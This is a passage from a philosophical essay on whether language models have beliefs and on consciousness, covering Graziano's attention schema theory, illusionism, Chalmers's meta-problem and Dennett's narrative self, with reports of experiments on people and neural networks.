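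One decision was whether to take a bet that wins two points if a claim is true and loses one if it is false. The bet is worth taking if the claim's probability is above one third. A model that puts the probability at 60% should therefore take the bet, and should also answer yes when told to act on any probability above 33%. If the model has a consistent degree of belief, a single number should predict all of its answers.

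Smolin and Wilder estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, their predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also predict answers to kinds of question they hadn't used to fit their method. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often answered differently when the same choice was presented as a bet. In two models they examined more closely, about half the variation in the probabilities the model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had happened to follow. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a particular conversation and not to the model as a whole.

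This is good evidence of belief in Dennett's sense, at least about the narrow questions in the experiment. Other tests suggest that some of these beliefs may not last. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol et al., 2026) found that newer models defended their key commitments better than older ones but eventually gave way under pressure in conversation. The two results are compatible, because one number could predict all of a model's answers today even if an hour of argument would change that number. People also give in to pressure, so what matters is how easily a model gives way and on which subjects.

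Other researchers look for beliefs inside the models, much as Fodor hoped to find them in the brain. They train a small program called a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report that altering the activity their probes identified reliably changed the models' behaviour, though the apparent beliefs were only moderately coherent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

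Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can settle questions about a model's beliefs. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what most experts think. It also can't easily distinguish believing something from accepting it for a particular purpose, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. To tell these apart, they argue, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaves, as one would to find out whether the lawyer believes her client.

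Schwitzgebel proposes the word "belief*" for a pattern of behaviour that resembles a believer's but may not involve conscious experience. He expects people to forget the asterisk. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think that they have them, but calls for more caution about consciousness. On Dennett's view, the best models in Smolin and Wilder's tests have beliefs about kidneys and werewolves in much the same sense as people do, whereas on Schwitzgebel's, a model without conscious experience is at most a borderline believer, however well we can predict what it will say.

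## Conscious awareness and the self

A woman who wants coffee also smells it and feels the warmth of the cup. Many people who accept that her desire is a pattern of tendencies doubt that her experience could be one. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that conscious awareness is a useful but inaccurate model of something the brain does. By awareness he means the fact that people experience anything at all, not the particular smells and colours they experience.

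### The brain's sketch of its own attention

In neuroscience, attention is the process by which the brain strengthens some signals relative to others. Suppose the signals from an apple and a cup are equally strong and compete to influence what someone does next. If attention makes the apple's signal four times as strong, it makes up 80% of the total and the cup's signal 20%. The person is then more likely to reach for the apple and to remember it later.

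Engineers know that something is easier to control with a model of it. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, give the example of the body schema, the brain's constantly updated model of the body's shape and position. If this model puts a woman's hand 10 centimetres to the left of where it is, and she reaches for a cup without looking, her hand will end up 10 centimetres to the right of the cup. People would move clumsily without a body schema, even though it leaves out most muscles and bones and is sometimes badly wrong, as when someone still feels an amputated arm.

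Graziano's attention schema theory, first proposed in 2011, holds that the brain has a similar model of attention. This model has no information about nerve cells or competing signals, because the brain doesn't need that information to direct attention. It represents attention only as something that moves from thing to thing, takes hold of one and makes it possible to act on it. When a woman looks at an apple, her brain links this model to its models of the apple and of herself. If she describes what is happening, she will say she has a kind of inner grasp of the apple, with no physical mechanism. According to Graziano, this is why people say they are aware of things.

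In *Are We Really Conscious?* (The New York Times, 2014), Graziano compares awareness to white light. He imagines early seventeenth-century scholars debating what purifies white light of all colour. The question had no answer, because white light is a mixture of colours, as Newton later discovered. The visual system represents it as bright and nearly colourless, and it still looks that way to people who know about Newton's discovery. Graziano thinks scientists who ask how the brain produces an immaterial feeling are like those scholars, and should ask instead why the brain represents itself as having one.

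Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014) replied that an approximate model of attention doesn't mean there is no consciousness, just as the fact that no single photon is white doesn't mean there is no white light. This seems right, because Newton changed what people believed about white light without giving them any reason to doubt that it exists.

### Caricature or illusion

Graziano largely agrees, which is why he calls awareness a caricature and not an illusion. *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022) compares awareness to a police sketch. Detectives who look for a flat man made of graphite will never find him, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is no suspect. Graziano thinks awareness is likewise an inaccurate picture of something real, namely attention.

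To show how one could check this, Graziano (*Illusionism Big and Small*, 2024) imagines a man who closes his eyes and describes something attached to his right shoulder, about a metre long with a joint in the middle. Scientists can work out that his brain is modelling his arm, because the arm roughly fits the description, moves when he says it moves, and can affect his nerve cells. Attention passes the same three tests, because it does roughly what people say awareness does, nearly always changes when their reports of awareness change, and can affect nerve cells. For example, a driver who says he didn't see a road sign almost certainly wasn't attending to it.

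Attention may therefore be the real thing behind awareness, as momentum was behind impetus. Another candidate comes from global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever information the brain broadcasts widely to its different systems. The brain might be modelling this broadcasting instead. Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) try to reconcile the two theories in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*. Graziano argues that a model of one process would also be a model of the other, because attention strengthens signals enough for the brain to broadcast them.

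People can sometimes attend to something without being aware of it. Some people with brain damage have blindsight: they deny seeing an object but can guess its features much better than chance. In experiments, a faint image can also attract the attention of people who say they didn't see it. Graziano counts such cases in favour of his theory, because any model is sometimes wrong about the thing it represents. But if he can explain both agreement and disagreement between attention and awareness, neither is good evidence for his theory unless he can also predict something about the exceptions. He does make one such prediction, that people will control their attention badly when they are unaware of what they are attending to.

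### Tests on people

In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (2020), Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues tested this prediction by showing people a cue before a target. A cue can attract attention automatically, and people can also learn to direct their attention to the location it predicts for the target. When participants saw the cue but didn't realise that it predicted the target, both effects remained. When they didn't see the cue at all, it still attracted their attention, but the learned effect was weaker. Graziano cites other experiments in which people had trouble keeping their attention on something they weren't aware of, or ignoring it when it was a distraction.

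These results fit the theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. To keep people from noticing a cue, experimenters usually make it faint or brief, or hide it with another image. A weak signal may carry too little information to report or to guide attention. In that case, awareness and control of attention would fail together, even if neither depended on the other. A more convincing test would compare identical cues that the same person sometimes notices and sometimes misses.

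Another set of experiments examined how people represent other people's attention. When people look at a picture of a face staring at an object, their brains produce a weak motion signal, as if something were flowing from the eyes to the object. They don't notice the signal, but it measurably affects how they see motion afterward. It also makes them slightly more likely to think the object will tip over. The effect disappears if the face wears a blindfold, or if people believe the face is attending to something else. When researchers hid a similar motion signal in pictures of several faces, it influenced people's judgments of which face was paying the most attention.

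No beam comes out of anyone's eyes, so this is good evidence that the brain can represent attention with a useful falsehood. But the beams represent other people's attention, and nobody reports seeing them, so we need further evidence that a similar model leads people to say they have experiences of their own. Graziano points to the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of each side of the brain. It becomes more active when people judge what others are attending to, and parts of it are also involved in their own attention. Damage there, especially on the right, can leave people unaware of everything on one side of them and unable to direct their attention to it. This is some evidence for such a model, but the damage may disrupt attention itself and not just a model of it.

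### Tests on artificial agents

Researchers can study what an attention schema does by building artificial agents with and without one, though they can't remove the schema from a person. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to catch a ball with a paddle on a screen full of random dots. A small window without dots represented the agent's attention, and the agent had to keep this window on the ball. The agent learned much better when it also had a simple model of where the window was.

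This is not very surprising, since attention is easier to control if you know where it is directed. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked when such a model is worth having. They gave a similar agent some spare capacity with no assigned use. The more uncertain the agent was about where its attention was, the more it used this capacity to track it. So an attention schema can develop without anyone building it in, but mainly when an agent can't easily tell what it is attending to.

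An attention schema may also help agents understand each other. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary results in which agents with one form of attention schema performed best. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted their design. They trained networks to distinguish pictures of two kinds of object, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, though this counted for only 5% of their training objective.

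The researchers then recorded how each network had distributed its attention and made a scrambled copy of every record. A second network, the receiver, had to learn to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. These were the average scores, where guessing would give 50%:

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without one | 54.6% | 52.8% |

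A schema in the sender raised the score by about 22 percentage points on average, and one in the receiver raised it by about 6. When the sender had no schema, giving the receiver one changed the score by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. Modelling its own attention therefore seems to have helped mainly by making a network easier for others to read. Networks with a schema were no better at classifying pictures, so the benefit doesn't come simply from a more complex network.

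However, there is another possible explanation. The networks with a schema also had extra parts that switched off some of their attention, which left zeros in the attention records. Attention with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled copy, whether or not the network predicts its own attention. Researchers could test this by using networks that switch off some of their attention without modelling it.

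In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in the same picture. On each turn, both chose some pixels without access to the other's choice. They shared a reward that increased with each newly coloured pixel and decreased if their choices overlapped. Pairs earned 2.04 on average when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner's choices remained cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema mainly made the network that had it easier to predict.

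Premakumar and colleagues found that neural networks trained to predict their own inner activity made that activity simpler. A system's simplified model of itself can therefore become more accurate by changing the system. Drawing straight lines on a map of the Underground, by contrast, doesn't straighten the tunnels.

In these experiments, the agent that tracked its window caught more balls, which gives some support to the claim that a simplified model of attention is useful. The agent never claimed to have an inner life, so the experiments don't show that people are reporting such a model when they talk about their experiences.

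### Illusionism

Illusionism is the philosopher Keith Frankish's name for the view that experience seems to have special properties that nothing really has. *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* quotes him as saying that illusionists "deny that experiences have phenomenal properties" and try to explain why they seem to have them. Phenomenal properties are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn feels. Many philosophers think that these qualities are private and impossible to describe fully, and that physics cannot explain them. Illusionists accept that people see red things and pull their hands away from fires, but they think that physical processes without these qualities are enough to explain this.

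Dennett called consciousness the brain's "user illusion" of itself, a term that software designers use for the desktop and its icons. Hoffman also uses the desktop comparison, but he treats objects such as tomatoes as the icons and consciousness as fundamental. Dennett thought that tomatoes are real and that the icons are what people find when they look inside their own minds.

Graziano avoids the word "illusion" because people take it to mean that nothing is there, though most illusions involve something real. In a well-known one, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but the lines themselves exist. Frankish also thinks that the brain misrepresents real states of its own, so he and Graziano disagree mainly about which word to use. Graziano does reject what he calls hard illusionism, the view that the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing. He thinks it unlikely that evolution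 would have led nearly everyone's brain to waste energy on such a model.

*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* reviews the arguments for illusionism. One is that a world without phenomenal properties is simpler. In another, Dennett describes a man who doesn't enjoy his usual morning coffee. The coffee may taste the same as always but he no longer likes that taste, or his preferences may be unchanged but the coffee now tastes different. Dennett argues that the man could not tell which from any inner fact, although people are supposed to know the qualities of their experience directly.

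This shows that people know less about their experiences than they might think, especially when comparing them over time, but it doesn't show that the qualities aren't there. The man can be unsure whether the coffee tastes the way it did last month and still be certain that it tastes of something now.

### When the seeming is the thing itself

His certainty leads to the main objection to illusionism, which is that an experience cannot differ from how it appears. A ruler can show that the two lines that look unequal are equal, and a prism can show that white light, which looks pure, is a mixture. But if someone seems to be in terrible pain, in the sense that it feels that way to her, then she is in terrible pain. The philosopher John Searle argued that where consciousness is concerned, the appearance is the reality. If so, the brain's model of an experience cannot be wrong about that experience.

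Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. Saying that the lines seem unequal to someone may mean that she has a certain visual experience, or only that her brain represents them as unequal and she is inclined to judge that they are. A computer with a faulty camera could report a red light that isn't there, although nobody supposes that it experiences red. Illusionists say that experience seems to have phenomenal properties only in the second sense. Graziano accepts the consequence that there is no subjective impression, "only information in a data-processing device".

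This makes illusionism consistent but doesn't give us a reason to believe it. Someone with a toothache will say that she isn't merely inclined to judge that her tooth hurts. Graziano answers that "I know it because I can feel it" assumes what it sets out to prove. He adds that having something in your brain isn't enough to know about it. Blood flows through the brain in a complex pattern that nobody can sense, because the brain doesn't turn it into information that people can think or talk about. A feeling would likewise have to affect nerve cells before anyone could report it, and he doesn't see how an immaterial feeling could do that.

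That is a serious problem for people who think feelings are immaterial, but much less so for those who think a pain is a process in the brain, because such a process can affect nerve cells. Graziano would say that the brain's model of the process must still be inaccurate, since all its models are. But a model can be right that something exists and wrong about what it is like, as common sense is about Eddington's table.

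### Why people think there is a problem

The philosopher David Chalmers is famous for the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes should be accompanied by experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he turned to the "meta-problem" of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. Saying that experience is mysterious is behaviour, so scientists should be able to explain it by what happens in the brain. Chalmers thinks everyone has to solve the meta-problem, whether or not they believe in phenomenal properties.

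Illusionists hope that nothing will be left to explain once someone has explained why people say they have experiences. Even if scientists can do this fully without mentioning experience, what people say may still be evidence that they have experiences. If experiences are brain processes, the explanation doesn't imply that people would say the same thing without them. Similarly, a physicist can explain why the mercury in a thermometer rises by mentioning only moving molecules. That doesn't mean it would have risen without heat, because the heat is the motion of the molecules.

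The argument is stronger against Chalmers, who doesn't think experiences are physical. He still rejects illusionism because, he argues, it implies that nobody feels pain, and people obviously do. An illusionist can answer that people do feel pain, if feeling pain means being in a state they hate and try to escape. They disagree about whether it involves anything more.

Graziano's theory is one possible solution to the meta-problem. According to *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, Dołęga and Dewhurst have proposed a version in which experience seems special because the attention schema contains so little detail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the body schema contains little detail too, yet people don't conclude that their arms are immaterial. A model can leave out a mechanism without implying that there is none, as the gas law leaves out molecules. Graziano could reply that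 people can see and touch their arms but have no everyday way of checking what attention is made of. That is plausible, but it means that the belief in an immaterial mind comes partly from how people interpret the model.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel tries to define consciousness by example. Seeing a colour, feeling a pain and picturing a house in your mind are conscious, while the release of growth hormone in your brain and your knowledge of a fact you aren't thinking about are not. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. The definition doesn't require this feature to have the disputed properties of being private, indescribable or immaterial, so scientists might discover that it is a physical process, just as chemists discovered what water is made of.

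Frankish doesn't object to this definition, but he thinks it is too neutral to count against illusionism. He is right that it leaves open what the shared feature is. But it lets someone say that consciousness exists without taking a position on the hard problem, just as people talked about water before they knew any chemistry. The definition would fail if the conscious examples had nothing important in common, just as the stones called "jade" turned out to be two different minerals.

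### The centre of a story

Graziano and Webb's example included models of the apple, the woman's attention and the woman herself. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), Dennett argued that a self is an abstraction much like a centre of gravity. He imagined a novel-writing machine that produces a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". Gilbert is a character, so it would be a mistake to look for him among the machine's parts. If the machine also had wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures matched what happened to it, the story would help people make sense of what the machine did, but Gilbert would still not be one of its parts.

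Dennett thought people are like this machine. They constantly tell stories about themselves, and the self is the central character in these stories. This implies that some questions about a self have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his back. A woman may wonder whether she ever really wanted to be a doctor. If nothing she did, said or felt in the past supports either answer, there may be no fact for her to discover.

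However, a self can't consist only of stories. A contributor to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* points out that a sense of self seems to appear in early infancy, probably before children have any model of their own life history. Gładziejewski distinguishes the narrative self, which includes memories, habits and social roles, from a minimal self, the sense of being a body that is in a particular place, has experiences and can act. He thinks the brain represents both as causes of patterns in what it senses.

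For example, a baby shaking a rattle feels her arm move, sees it move and hears a noise. Suppose that each of these signals is as likely to be on as off at any moment. Recording them separately takes three bits per moment. If each signal matches a single cause, "I am shaking it", 19 times out of 20, recording the cause takes one bit and correcting each signal takes about 0.3 bits, for a total of less than two bits. As with Dennett's bar code, the shorter description works only because the pattern is there. Gładziejewski suggests that the behaviour of some people with dissociative disorders is so disjointed that a model with two narrative selves would compress it better than a model with one.

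He then asks why people who agree about all this still disagree about whether selves exist. Some philosophers conclude that there are no selves, others that selves are real patterns. He thinks they differ only in what they require of a self. In many Western and Eastern traditions, a self is a lasting, unified thing, such as a soul, that makes someone the same person throughout her life, but nothing in the brain's model has to correspond to such a thing.

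To show the difference, he imagines two gliders in the Game of Life. Someone pauses the game, swaps two cells of one for two cells of the other and starts it again. The game continues exactly as it would have, with a glider in each place. Nothing on the grid could determine whether each glider stayed where it was or the two partly changed places. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is similar, and that there is no deeper fact about whether a future person is you beyond how her mind and body are connected to yours.

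Gładziejewski's diagnosis seems right, but the dispute is still about more than words. Suppose a machine could make an exact copy of a woman, including her memories, and then destroy the original. If she is a soul, the copy may be somebody else, and she has good reason to be afraid. If she is a pattern, the pattern continues, but the machine could also have made two copies, and she couldn't be identical to both. People plan for their old age and fear death partly because they assume there is always an answer to whether a future person will be them.

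The narrative self also differs from a glider because people's descriptions of themselves affect what they do. A man who thinks of himself as someone who keeps promises may keep one for that reason. Keeping it makes his self-description more accurate, much as the networks became simpler by learning to predict themselves. The pattern is no less real for this, because other people can rely on his promises however he came to keep them.

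### Patterns and pain

Much of what applies to fluids also applies to awareness. We can predict behaviour from reports of awareness, since a driver who says she has seen a cyclist will probably steer round him. Someone who believes in phenomenal properties can accept that this pattern is real, and an illusionist can accept that "she saw him" is true. People may also be right that they are aware while misunderstanding what awareness is.

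But Wallace's criterion relies on usefulness, which seems a poor test of whether someone is in pain. If an anaesthetic fails during an operation, whether the patient is suffering can't depend on how useful that description is to the surgeon. One could answer, as with fluids, that it depends on how the underlying process behaves, whether or not anyone finds the description useful.

We would then need to know which details of the process matter. For a gas, that depends on what someone wants to predict, but there seems to be a fact about which differences in the brain change how pain feels, whatever anyone wants to predict. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set the hard problem aside and sort theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical, from outward behaviour to the whole organism in its environment. Their estimate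 of the probability that current language models can be conscious ranges from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how one reads the evidence and how much weight one gives each level.

The brain's model of experience is also harder to check than its other models. A prism shows what white light is made of, and a salt meter shows what a frog's colours leave out. Scientists can measure attention, but they have no instrument that compares a pain with how it seems. Illusionists would expect this, because they think there is nothing further to measure. But we would equally expect it if a pain is exactly what it seems to be.

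Finally, people care whether pain is only a pattern in the brain, while nobody is worse off if a fluid is only a pattern in its atoms. Illusionists can say that pain is bad because it takes over a person's attention, ruins her plans and makes her desperate for it to stop. Critics reply that this leaves out the main reason she wants it to stop, which is that it hurts. Illusionists agree that it hurts, but think hurting consists of effects like these.
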